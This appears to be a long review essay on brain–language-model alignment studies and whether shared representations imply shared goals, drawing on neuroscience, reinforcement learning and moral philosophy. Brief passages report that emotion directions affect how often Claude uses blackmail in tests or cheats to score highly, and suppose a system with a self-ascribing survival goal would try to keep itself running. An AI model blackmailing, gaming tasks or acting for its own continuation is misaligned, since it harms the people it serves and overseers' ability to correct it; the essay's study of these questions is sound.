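The brain probably predicts words, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on brain scores. A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is its probability given the preceding words. After "I take my coffee with milk and", "sugar" has low surprisal and "gravel" has high. According to the 2026 review *Linguistics and human brain*, surprisal reliably predicts brain responses to words, including the size of the N400, an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Even very simple models that use only the last few words give useful estimates of surprisal.

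It is much less clear that prediction explains why language models fit brain data. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) proposes instead that training on next-word prediction leads a network to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. The brain might use similar features without having learned them by predicting words. On this account, next-word accuracy and brain scores rise together because both depend on good features.

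The two accounts differ on what should happen as models get better at prediction. *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies by López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), describes work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain about as well as models trained on billions, even though the extra text improved word prediction. This favours feature discovery, because if the brain were optimised for prediction, models should presumably keep becoming more like it as they predict better. However, Hosseini and colleagues used the same passages as Schrimpf and colleagues and split them at random.

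Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, compared the words that matter for predicting brain activity from a language model with those that matter for predicting the next word. They gave five models a chapter of *Harry Potter* that eight people had read in a brain scanner. For each kind of prediction, they traced the error back through the model to estimate how much each word had contributed. The two sets of important words overlapped more than chance would produce, but not much. Next-word prediction relied mainly on grammar and on words at the very start and end of the context, whereas brain prediction relied on a wider stretch of recent text, and more on word meanings and events in the story.

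Some of this difference is expected, because each brain image covers about four words and the regression used four images at a time, but the pattern held when the researchers used fewer images. The result suggests that a model matches the brain mostly for reasons other than those that make it good at guessing the next word. It doesn't rule out prediction in the brain, since a model can learn a feature in order to predict words and a regression can then use that feature for something else.

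### Three languages and no common hierarchy

If language models matched brain activity only in English, the match might depend on quirks of English texts. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They held out whole sections of the story for testing, which avoids the problem Feghhi and colleagues found. A multilingual version of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, predicted brain activity better than chance in many of the same regions in all three languages.

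The scores were low, averaging at most 0.038 across large brain networks. They were highest in the primary auditory cortex, where a model might score well partly because its inputs followed the timing of the spoken words. But the overlap between languages makes it unlikely that one language or one translation explains the whole match.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the model's layers follow the brain's stages of processing. If they do, early layers should best predict auditory areas, and later layers should best predict areas that combine meaning over longer periods. In most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted brain activity, even though the representations, compared using CKA, changed steadily from layer to layer. The layer that best predicted each region also followed no common pattern across languages. Two models trained to predict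 the next word, GPT-2 and the larger Mistral, showed no orderly progression either.

In the same study, static embeddings predicted brain responses at least as well as BERT did. Context did add something, because in 46 of 416 regions BERT's last layer explained variance that its input layer could not, while the reverse was never true. The test may have understated the value of context, since BERT received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, and the story's grammar is simple. Surprisal did not explain the results, because it fell from layer to layer while the brain score followed a U shape.

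Faster recordings gave a different result. HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words* describes an experiment in which Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity while people listened to a 30-minute podcast. The order in which brain responses to a word unfolded closely matched the order of a language model's layers. fMRI takes an image only every two seconds, so it would miss a sequence that is over within a second. In vision models, too, layer depth matched the timing of brain responses much more closely than their location. Brain responses could therefore follow the order of the layers in time without following it across the cortex. Any system that builds complex features out of simpler ones would have to compute the simple ones first, so a shared order is only modest evidence for a shared mechanism.

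A stricter test gave a wholly negative result. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that a prediction score alone shouldn't count as alignment, and sets four requirements:

1. The model must predict brain activity better than simple features and several controls, such as its own activations shifted in time.
2. Its pattern of matches across brain sites must resemble the pattern between one brain and another.
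3. Removing a particular mechanism from the model must harm predictions at the sites where that mechanism should matter.
4. The match must be reasonably close to the similarity between brain recordings.

Jia assessed 146 combinations of models and recordings, and none met any of the requirements. An artificial signal planted in the data passed all four tests, so passing is possible in principle. In one dataset, recordings from one session also passed the second test when used in place of the model.

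The result is probably less damaging than it sounds. Of 414 comparisons of prediction accuracy, only 35 had a positive raw correlation, and 378 came from a single MEG dataset. The model features may have predicted these data too poorly for the stricter tests to matter. Jia also did not apply all four tests to a real brain, so it is unclear whether another person's brain would pass. Jia limits the conclusion to the data analysed.

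### Regions that respond to concepts

If language models matched only the brain's handling of words, they should fit best in areas specialised for language. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for areas that respond to a concept however it is presented. They used scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "emotion", in sentences, in pictures and in clouds of related words. For each voxel they averaged its responses to each concept in each format, which gave three lists of 180 numbers, and computed

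C = (r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, word clouds) + r(word clouds, pictures)) / 3,

where r is the correlation between two lists. A voxel with a high C that responds strongly to sentences about birds also responds strongly to pictures of birds.

Fifteen transformers, some trained only on text and others on both text and images, predicted brain activity better in regions with more such voxels. Across 360 areas of the cortex, the correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. In one region near the visual system, prediction accuracy rose with C but had no relation to how strongly the voxels responded to language. So the models' fit isn't confined to areas that process language as such.

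Voxels that respond consistently are easier for any model to predict, but the trend remained after an adjustment for noise. A regression could also perform better if sentences about the same concept, such as birds, were in both the training and test sets. This overlap can't explain the result for word clouds, because the researchers combined all the responses to a concept's word cloud into one, so no concept could be in both sets.

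The larger doubt is that some of the "cross-modal" consistency may come from reading the same word in all three formats. Each picture appeared with the concept word beside it, and the participants' task was to think about what the word meant. An experiment with pictures alone would better test whether language models match representations that don't depend on words.

### Training brain-relevant information out of a model

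All this evidence is correlational. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, instead changed how well a model matched the brain and looked at what happened to its language abilities. They used three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with 1 billion parameters) and scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme. The procedure was as follows:

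1. Attach a second output to the model, which tries to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's last layer.
2. Train this output to predict as well as it can, but reverse the sign of the correction it sends back into the model. The model's representations then change in whatever way makes the brain harder to predict.
3. Keep training the model on its usual word-prediction task at the same time, so that it doesn't simply get worse at language.
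4. Train a control model in exactly the same way, but with the brain images in shuffled order, so that there is no real link between text and brain activity to remove.
5. Compare the two models on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language.

The researchers compared only pairs of models in which the match with the brain had clearly dropped and word prediction had not. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* scans, this left six of the eight participants. Averaged over all combinations of models and scans, the altered models did significantly worse than the controls on the language tests. The effect was significant for BERT and Llama but not quite significant for GPT-2 with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055). With the radio stories, GPT-2's results were inconsistent, apparently because the procedure had removed less. Losses seemed largest for grammar and meaning, but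 no single area of language showed a significant loss on average.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match the brain better. These models outperformed the controls in every setting and the original models in most.

The experiment shows that language tasks use some of the same information that predicts brain activity, which a correlation between brain scores and ability could not establish, but it doesn't identify that information. Brain activity during reading depends on the meanings and grammatical roles of words, among other things, so training a model to predict it poorly probably removes some of the information needed for the tests. The shuffled control rules out damage from the training procedure, but it doesn't rule out this explanation for the losses. Removing information about another property of the text that is just as easy to predict but unrelated to the brain would show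 whether the losses are specific to brain-relevant information. Until someone does that, the claim that models need to resemble the brain to be good at language goes further than the evidence.

### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Ordinary texts rarely include such pairs, so a model could predict brain responses well without representing who did what to whom. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025; revised in *eLife*, May 2026) tested this with 108 specially designed sentences. Thirty people read each sentence four times in a high-resolution scanner. The sentences came in six sets built from similar words. One set starts from "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add or replace a detail, while others swap parts of the sentence, changing the roles but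 keeping most of the words.

The researchers used RSA to compare brain activity with four ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averages the static embeddings of the sentence's words and so ignores their order. Another uses the vectors that transformers produce. The other two represent roles explicitly. A hybrid model keeps a separate vector for each role, such as the person who brings something, and a graph model represents the sentence as a network of relations.

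| Representation | RSA with the brain's language areas, sentences with similar words |
|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 |

Word averages correlated negatively with the brain because of how the sentences were designed. Averaging gives the swapped sentences nearly identical representations, but the brain's responses differed more between them than between sentences with a changed detail. Transformers separated the swapped sentences better than word averages did, but less than the two models with explicit roles. When the researchers included pairs from different sets, which have few words in common, all four representations correlated positively with the brain, and transformers did no better than word averages. A benchmark of ordinary sentences could therefore easily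 miss the difference.

Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain and transformers represent sentence meaning differently, but even the best correlation with the brain data was only 0.07. When they asked other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, they were surprised to find that those ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data either, close to the transformers' score. Either the scans picked up something other than meaning as people judge it, or people's ratings leave out something that the brain represents. This weakens the case that the transformers' low score shows that they fail to represent meaning as people do.

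Behavioural evidence agrees with the brain scans, though. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied whether four language models' sentence representations capture who did what to whom, and found that they differ from people's similarity judgements in this respect. Neither study shows that language models lack this information, and current models can usually answer questions about who bit whom. Roles might account for little of the variation in a model's activations but much of the variation in the brain's, which would be a difference in geometry rather than in information.

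### Which brain systems researchers have tested

Most of this research has looked at how people understand language. Of the 25 studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, 22 used encoding models, usually with recordings of people reading passages, listening to stories or watching films. The reviewers see the results as support for the platonic representation hypothesis, though they report disagreement over whether larger models match the brain better. In one study, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once the researchers corrected for the number of units.

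*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of brain systems. The researchers made six versions of each of three language models, specialised in the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life and abstract ideas. They made each version either by giving the model an instruction or by training it further on suitable text. They then ranked the six versions by how well each predicted responses in the brain regions that earlier studies had linked to each specialism. If specialisation made no difference, the matching version would have an average rank of 3.5.

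The matching version did better than that in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, significantly in 12. Training on irrelevant changes of style, such as pirate English, had no comparable effect. The advantage was small, averaging about 0.55 places. Versions with randomly reassigned labels gained 0.31 places when the researchers chose their settings in the same way, so part of the advantage comes from that choice. The remaining advantage suggests that models trained on text already have somewhat separate representations of, for example, numbers and other people, and that these correspond loosely to the brain's divisions.

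None of the six systems deals with valuation or motivation, meaning how the brain assigns value to outcomes and drives a person to pursue them. The closest work in the review by López-Cardona and colleagues is a study of moral judgement by Meek and colleagues, who trained models on moral scenarios or directly on brain scans. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' performance or their match with the brain.

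Yang and colleagues found that BERT predicted activity in the caudate, putamen and amygdala, which are involved in reward and emotion, among other things. But their participants were listening to a story, *The Little Prince*, and had nothing to choose or gain, and these regions also help people follow the order of events. The activity could therefore reflect the plot rather than what the listeners wanted.

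## Knowing what someone wants and wanting it

Suppose researchers did find a close match between a language model's activations and the human brain's valuation systems, in people making real choices. The model might then share people's goals, or it might only represent accurately what people choose and why. "Shared goal concepts" could mean any of four things:

1. The system represents what people want.
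2. The system represents outcomes as good or bad for someone.
3. The system has internal quantities that steer its own choices.
4. The system has the same final goals as people, so it pursues the same outcomes for their own sake.

Meanings 1 and 2 describe goal concepts, while 3 and 4 describe goals. A system can fit each meaning without fitting the next. A toddler who has tasted antifreeze may want more because it is sweet. A program trained to predict what toddlers reach for could represent that desire without representing that antifreeze is poisonous. A program that sorts hospital records by whether a treatment helped or harmed the patient represents outcomes as good or bad for someone, but harm to a patient never counts against any of its choices. A chess program scores each position by how favourable it is and picks moves that lead to high scores. People's choices also seem to depend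 on how they value their options, but few people value winning at chess above all else.

A system can also have a later item on the list without the earlier ones. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than its setting, so the difference between the two temperatures controls what it does, even though the thermostat doesn't represent anyone's wishes.

### The swindler and the chess players

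A man phones an elderly woman, pretends to be her grandson and says he needs bail money. For the trick to work, he has to know that she wants her grandson to be safe, that she will probably keep a family embarrassment to herself, and how much she can pay without help from the bank. He also knows that losing the money will hurt her. Her real grandson may know all the same things and use them to protect her. If the swindler understands her wishes better, he gets better at taking her savings. He can do this without wanting her to suffer, as long as he gives her loss no weight.

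The swindler and his victim both want the money, but each wants to have it personally. *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson, 2017) calls thoughts like "I am tired" self-ascribing, because they are about whoever thinks them. "I want to have the money" is also self-ascribing, so two people can have goals that are worded the same but directly conflict. A system that acquired the human goal of staying alive in this self-ascribing form would try to keep itself running, which might or might not be good for people.

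Chess separates the description of the world from the goal more cleanly. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) describes the two parts that programmers usually give a learning system for the game. The first describes the board: where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and whether a king or rook has already moved, which affects the right to castle. The second is a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Two strong players can agree on everything in the first part and on much that follows from it, such as which pieces are in danger, that White will win in four moves, and who benefits from that. White then looks for moves that bring about that win, while Black looks for moves that prevent it.

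The usual similarity measures would not detect this difference. Suppose a unit in White's network has an activation of 3 when White is far ahead and −3 when Black is, and the corresponding unit in Black's network has the opposite signs. Because (−3) × (−3) equals 3 × 3, the two kernels are identical, and RSA, CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score would all equal 1, their maximum. An encoding model would give the unit a weight of the opposite sign and predict brain activity equally well. The activations could also be the same in both networks, with only the step that turns them into a move reversed.

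### One map and two sets of rewards

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, allows an exact version of this argument. It uses the successor representation, which describes each state by the states likely to follow it. Dayan (1993) introduced this representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. DeepMind's *The hippocampus as a 'predictive map'* gives the example of someone leaving work, who will probably soon be commuting, then collecting the children from school, and later at home. DeepMind's researchers propose that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, represents situations this way.

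A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a fixed policy, Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, define the entry of the table M for a starting state s and a later state s′ as

M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′)], starting from s₀ = s,

where 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the system is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount γ, which is less than 1, makes later visits count for less. M therefore records expected future visits, including the present one. If r lists the reward in each state, the values of all the states, meaning the total discounted reward to expect from each, are

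V = Mr.

Suppose that from a state S the policy goes to L or R with equal chance, the episode then ends, and the discount is 0.9. S counts as 1 because the system is already there. L and R each count as 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

| Starting state | Visits to S | Visits to L | Visits to R | Value with +1 at L, −1 at R | Value with −1 at L, +1 at R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
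| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The value of S is zero in both cases because the random policy gains as much as it loses. But if the system in S now chooses the better of the two next states, it will go to L with the original rewards and to R with the reversed ones. M is the same in both cases, so someone who could inspect only M would know where the random policy leads but not which state the system would choose.

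Animals can also learn about a place before it contains anything they want. In a latent-learning test, an animal explores a maze with no reward in it. The experimenter later adds a reward and checks whether the animal immediately takes the shortest route to it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, note that animals sometimes adjust to changed rewards without further training and sometimes fail to. The successor representation allows this adjustment, but it works poorly when a passage is newly blocked, because M still records visits along the old route.

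*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to a humanoid robot, training a controller before giving it any particular task. One network, B, turns each state into a vector, and another, F, helps predict which states the robot will reach. To set a task, a user assigns a reward r(s) to each of a sample of states, and the program averages r(s)B(s) over the sample. The controller takes the resulting vector, z, as an input and acts to maximise the reward. Reversing every reward reverses the sign of z. This changes the robot's behaviour and F's predictions, since F also takes z as an input, but all the trained weights stay the same.

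But the robot's goals are not entirely separate from its weights. During training, the researchers also penalised movements that could damage the robot and rewarded movements that resembled recordings of people. The controller keeps these tendencies whatever task it receives, so the robot would still move somewhat like a person if a user reversed z.

### How goals shape representations

In the example with S, L and R, M stays the same only because the policy does. New rewards change the values at once. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) points out that M depends on the policy, and that the policy changes once the system acts on the new rewards. A system that has learned to go to L every time has the row (1, 0.9, 0) for S, while one trained with the reversed rewards has (1, 0, 0.9). If each state's row serves as its representation, S is closest to L and furthest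 from R in the first system, and the other way round in the second. The RSA score between the two systems is then −1, compared with 1 under the shared random policy. Opposite goals can therefore show up very clearly in a representation of what the system is going to do, but they need not show up in a representation of what each action would lead to, since turning left leads to L in both systems.

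Goals can also affect which states a system distinguishes, and Amir and colleagues make the strongest case for this. Someone trying to cross a busy road needs to notice the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to notice which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. Amir and colleagues draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. On this view, an animal's goals and its way of dividing up the world develop together, and no correct set of states exists before the goals.

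Amir and colleagues express this mathematically by treating a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience. Patterns that rank equally belong to the same state. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there are equivalent. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't.

This is a good reason to doubt that representations and goals are fully independent, and it gives some support to the idea that human-like goals may have shaped a system with human-like categories. But reversing the ranking would not change the states, because patterns that were tied would still be tied. A person who wants to avoid the café divides the routes in the same way as the person who wants coffee.

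The same is true of bisimulation, a standard way of simplifying problems in reinforcement learning by grouping equivalent states. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) defines two states as equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of equivalent states. Reversing the sign of every reward leaves the groups unchanged, because equal rewards remain equal.

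Real networks don't always group states this neatly. Halvagal and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture up to their output layers to reach a goal in the same maze, and both learned to do it. One learned by estimating how much reward each action would eventually bring, and developed similar representations for places that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries. The other learned mainly by adjusting its policy directly, and developed similar representations for places with the same best action. Only 5 percent of the pairs of places that shared a best action were also equivalent by symmetry, so the two groupings were quite different. A third network estimated rewards but gathered experience the same way as the policy-based one. Its representations resembled those of the first network, so the learning objective seems to have caused the difference.

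Two systems can thus pursue the same goal with different representations. When states are grouped by best action, reversing the rewards can also change the groups. Suppose three actions are worth 3, 2 and 1 in one state and 3, 1 and 2 in another. The first action is best in both, so the states are grouped together. With the signs reversed, the third action is best in one state and the second in the other, so the states are separated. In a case like this, a difference in goals may show up in the kernels, but in general we can't infer whether two systems have the same goals from whether their kernels match.

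There is also a limit to how many goals one representation can serve. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) analysed the type of method behind the humanoid robot. They proved that, in an environment with finitely many states, its vectors need at least as many entries as there are combinations of a state and an action. With fewer entries, its estimates of the best achievable value can be wrong by any amount for some rewards. Practical systems always have fewer, so their representations suit some goals better than others.

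Sharing people's representations might therefore narrow the range of goals that a system can pursue well. A system that doesn't distinguish L from R can't prefer one to the other, and a system without the concept of a promise can't aim to keep promises. But the concept is just as useful to a system that aims to break them. A system with human-like representations would probably tend to have goals about things that people recognise, but it could either seek those things or avoid them.

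### Does judging something good involve wanting it?

All these examples separate representing an outcome as good from being moved to bring it about. Some philosophers deny that the two are always separate. Motivational internalism, in the simple version that Faraci and McPherson discuss, is the view that anyone who judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it, at least somewhat. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary, and hold that people usually act on their ethical judgements because of a further desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

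The philosopher Michael Smith argues for internalism with an example. He is unsure whether to give to a famine-relief appeal, you persuade him that he should, and the collector then knocks at the door. You would expect him to give, and if he didn't, you would look for a special explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. If he had concluded only that he could give, his refusal wouldn't be puzzling. The judgement that he ought to give therefore seems to bring some motivation with it.

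When a person's moral judgement changes, their motivation also tends to change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006). Someone who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise will ordinarily lose the motivation to keep the promise and become motivated to help. Externalists can explain this by saying that the person has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Internalists ask why everyone who makes moral judgements should have this desire, but externalists can answer that most people have it and some don't.

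The main argument for externalism is that some people seem to make ethical judgements without being moved by them. Someone with severe depression may sincerely believe that they ought to call a friend and have no motivation to do it. Under internalism, ethical judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them, so one such case would refute it. Internalists often reply that the person does have some motivation, perhaps too weak to notice. That is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test. It is easier to defend a more modest version, in which ethical judgements motivate people unless something like depression interferes.

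Psychopaths are another possible counterexample, since some seem to know that what they do is wrong but not care. Internalists can reply that a psychopath who calls an action "wrong" means only that other people call it wrong. Faraci and McPherson add that psychopaths seem indifferent to morality, which is not obviously the same as indifference to their own conclusions about what they ought to do.

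Even if internalism is true, it doesn't apply to every representation of an outcome as good or bad for someone. The swindler judges that losing her savings would be bad for the woman, but simple internalism is about the judgement that he ought not to take them, which he may never make. The reply about psychopaths also implies that a system could apply ethical words just as people do without making any ethical judgements. A language model might label actions right or wrong with perfect accuracy but give those labels no weight in its own choices. An internalist and an externalist would agree about what such a model was likely to do, but the internalist would deny that it was making ethical judgements, while the externalist could say that it was making them without being motivated by them.

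The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a shopper with a list of things to buy and a detective who follows him, writing down what he puts in his cart. Both lists may include "butter", but if the list and the cart don't match, the shopper should change what is in the cart, while the detective should change the list. Beliefs work like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. According to the Humean theory of motivation, every action needs a desire as well as a belief. A Humean who accepts internalism has good reason to conclude that ethical judgements are a kind of desire. On that view, a network trained only to predict people's ethical verdicts would have a copy of the shopper's list but use it as the detective does.

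Other philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, reject the Humean theory and hold that a moral belief can motivate by itself. In one version, a person who fully understands a situation, in light of a broader understanding of how to live, is necessarily moved to act well. If this were true, convergence would have its greatest bearing on goals, because a system that understood people's lives well enough would have a motive to treat them well. Stronger motives might still outweigh it. Contemporary philosophers reject the idea, which J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, that knowing the good overrides every contrary inclination.

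One Humean objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that if beliefs were enough to motivate, people with the same beliefs should be motivated in the same way. The swindler and the real grandson seem to be a counterexample. A defender of McDowell's position could reply that the swindler doesn't fully understand what the loss will mean to the woman. But he understands it well enough to predict what she will fear, whom she will tell and how much she will pay. If the only evidence that his understanding is incomplete is that he goes through with the theft, we can't use the theory to predict whether a system that understands people equally well will help them or rob them.

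## Experiments on shared values, preferences and motives

Philosophers haven't settled whether a system that understands people will want what they want, but researchers can study how existing systems choose. Language models represent a good deal about human values and emotions, and different models often state similar preferences. They agree less when they have to act on those preferences. A little extra training can also make a model's behaviour broadly harmful.

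### Learning what people value

A system that groups actions as people do should be better able to predict, from a few examples of what someone approves of, what else they approve of. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper" and "Wear a scary costume to the costume party". Some participants judged how similar the actions were, two at a time. Others rated each action from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness.

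The researchers obtained similarities for the same actions from 20 language models and correlated each model's similarities with people's, which is a form of RSA. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. They then gave each model's table of similarities to a simple learning program as its fixed kernel. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received people's average rating of it, plus some noise, as a reward. This phase used 25 of the actions. The program then had to choose among the other 25 without feedback.

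Programs with more human-like kernels generally chose better-rated new actions. The correlation between a kernel's resemblance to people's judgements and the average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. A human-like kernel didn't help programs choose difficult actions, perhaps because people disagree about what is difficult.

As a control, the researchers made a kernel from the length of each description. It treats stealing the quarter and wearing the costume as similar because the two sentences are about equally long. With this kernel, the new actions the program chose had an average morality rating of 52, compared with 71 for a kernel made from people's similarity judgements. The length kernel did better during learning when the reward was the length of the description, so human-like similarities aren't best for every task.

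People judging how similar two actions are may partly consider whether both are wrong, so the human kernel may already contain some moral information. The effect was also much weaker (a correlation of 0.10 with reward) when nine language models chose the actions themselves. Those models hardly ever chose an immoral action, which left little room for differences.

The program's goal came entirely from the reward. Its predicted ratings for new actions are roughly

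ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y,

where y lists the ratings received so far, K holds the similarities among the actions already tried, and K* holds the similarities between those actions and the new ones. Reversing the sign of every rating reverses every prediction but leaves K and K* unchanged. A human-like kernel would therefore be just as useful to a program that received rewards for immoral actions. The experiment is fairly good evidence that human-like representations make human values easier to learn, but not that a system with such representations will adopt those values.

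### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's language models. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. To find a direction in activation space for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.

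These directions reflect the meaning of a situation as well as its wording. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller. The direction for "terrified" was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, though the messages were otherwise identical.

The arrangement of the directions also resembles the way people rate emotions. The main axis of variation correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second axis at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because even simple word embeddings might have the same structure.

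They then tested whether the directions affect the model's stated choices between activities. They offered it pairs from a list of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

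The researchers also steered the model by adding these directions to its activations while it read about an activity. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85). The researchers report that emotion directions also affect how often the model uses blackmail in tests or cheats to get a high score on a task.

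The directions came from stories about fictional characters, yet they influenced the model's own choices. This is some of the best evidence that a goal concept can help guide a system's own behaviour. However, the researchers added the directions to the words describing an activity, so steering may have changed how pleasant the activity seemed rather than how much weight the model gives to pleasantness. The model also didn't have to carry out the activities it chose.

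The emotion directions mostly represented whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, whether the user's, a character's or that of the reply the model was about to give. They did not track a lasting mood. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) adds that a single consistent pattern for each emotion may not be very human-like, since the brain activity that accompanies a human emotion varies from case to case. *how emotions affect llms*, from Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, calls it debatable whether we can learn about the brain's emotional computations from those of a language model.

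### Reward and moral judgement in the brain

Brains and AI systems seem to learn from rewards in partly similar ways. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is larger than expected and less when it is smaller. On the traditional account, these neurons all compare the reward with the same average prediction. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney et al., 2020) tested an idea from AI research, in which different units learn more optimistic or more pessimistic predictions and together represent the whole range of possible rewards.

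Suppose a mouse receives either 0 or 10 drops of water, with equal probability. A cell's prediction V rises by α⁺ times any positive surprise and falls by α⁻ times any negative one. It settles, on average, where the two balance:

α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻).

If the two rates are equal, V is 5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, V is 7.5, and if α⁻ is three times α⁺, V is 2.5. Six drops would then be better than expected for the cells with a V of 5 or 2.5, and worse than expected for the optimistic cell, with a V of 7.5. Recordings from mice fitted this account. The reward size at which a cell's response switched from a decrease to an increase differed between cells, in line with each cell's relative sensitivity to good and bad surprises.

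This similarity is in how systems represent the size of a reward. The same equation applies whether the reward is water, money or points in a game, so two systems could both learn this way and pursue completely different things.

Cross and colleagues (2021) trained an artificial network by reinforcement learning to play Atari video games, then used its activations to predict fMRI scans of people playing the same games. The network's hidden layers predicted activity along a pathway from visual areas to the parietal cortex, which helps to link vision with action. The network learned to maximise its score, and the people presumably also wanted to do well, so the experiment suggests that systems with a shared goal can develop similar representations. It doesn't test whether systems with similar representations develop a shared goal.

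Moral judgement bears more directly on human values. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used brain scans of people judging how wrong various actions were. This appears to be the moral-judgement study that the review by López-Cardona and colleagues credits to a co-author, Austin Meek. Three models from the BERT family predicted the brain responses with average correlations of 0.17 to 0.27. Further training didn't significantly improve the match, and the best score rose only from 0.271 to 0.273.

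The models also predicted activity in regions linked to moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the researchers included as a control. The scores may therefore reflect general features of reading a story, such as sentence length, which also inflated other comparisons between language models and brains. The models were small and fairly old even in 2024, so the result doesn't rule out a closer match for newer models.

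### Do models' preferences grow more alike?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' preferences become more similar as the models become more capable. They used 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeatedly made each model choose between two outcomes, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit

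P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking can account for most of a model's choices.

The fit improved with scale. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. For the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples contained a cycle. A linear readout of the activations could also predict the utilities, more accurately in larger models. The utilities of different models became more alike with scale, which the researchers call utility convergence.

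Falling noise could explain part of this last trend. Suppose all the models had the same underlying preferences, but noise made up half of the variance in the small models' measured utilities and a tenth in the large models'. The measured utilities of two small models would then correlate at 0.5 and those of two large models at 0.9, even though the large models' underlying preferences were no more alike. Smaller models do make less consistent choices, so some effect of this kind is likely.

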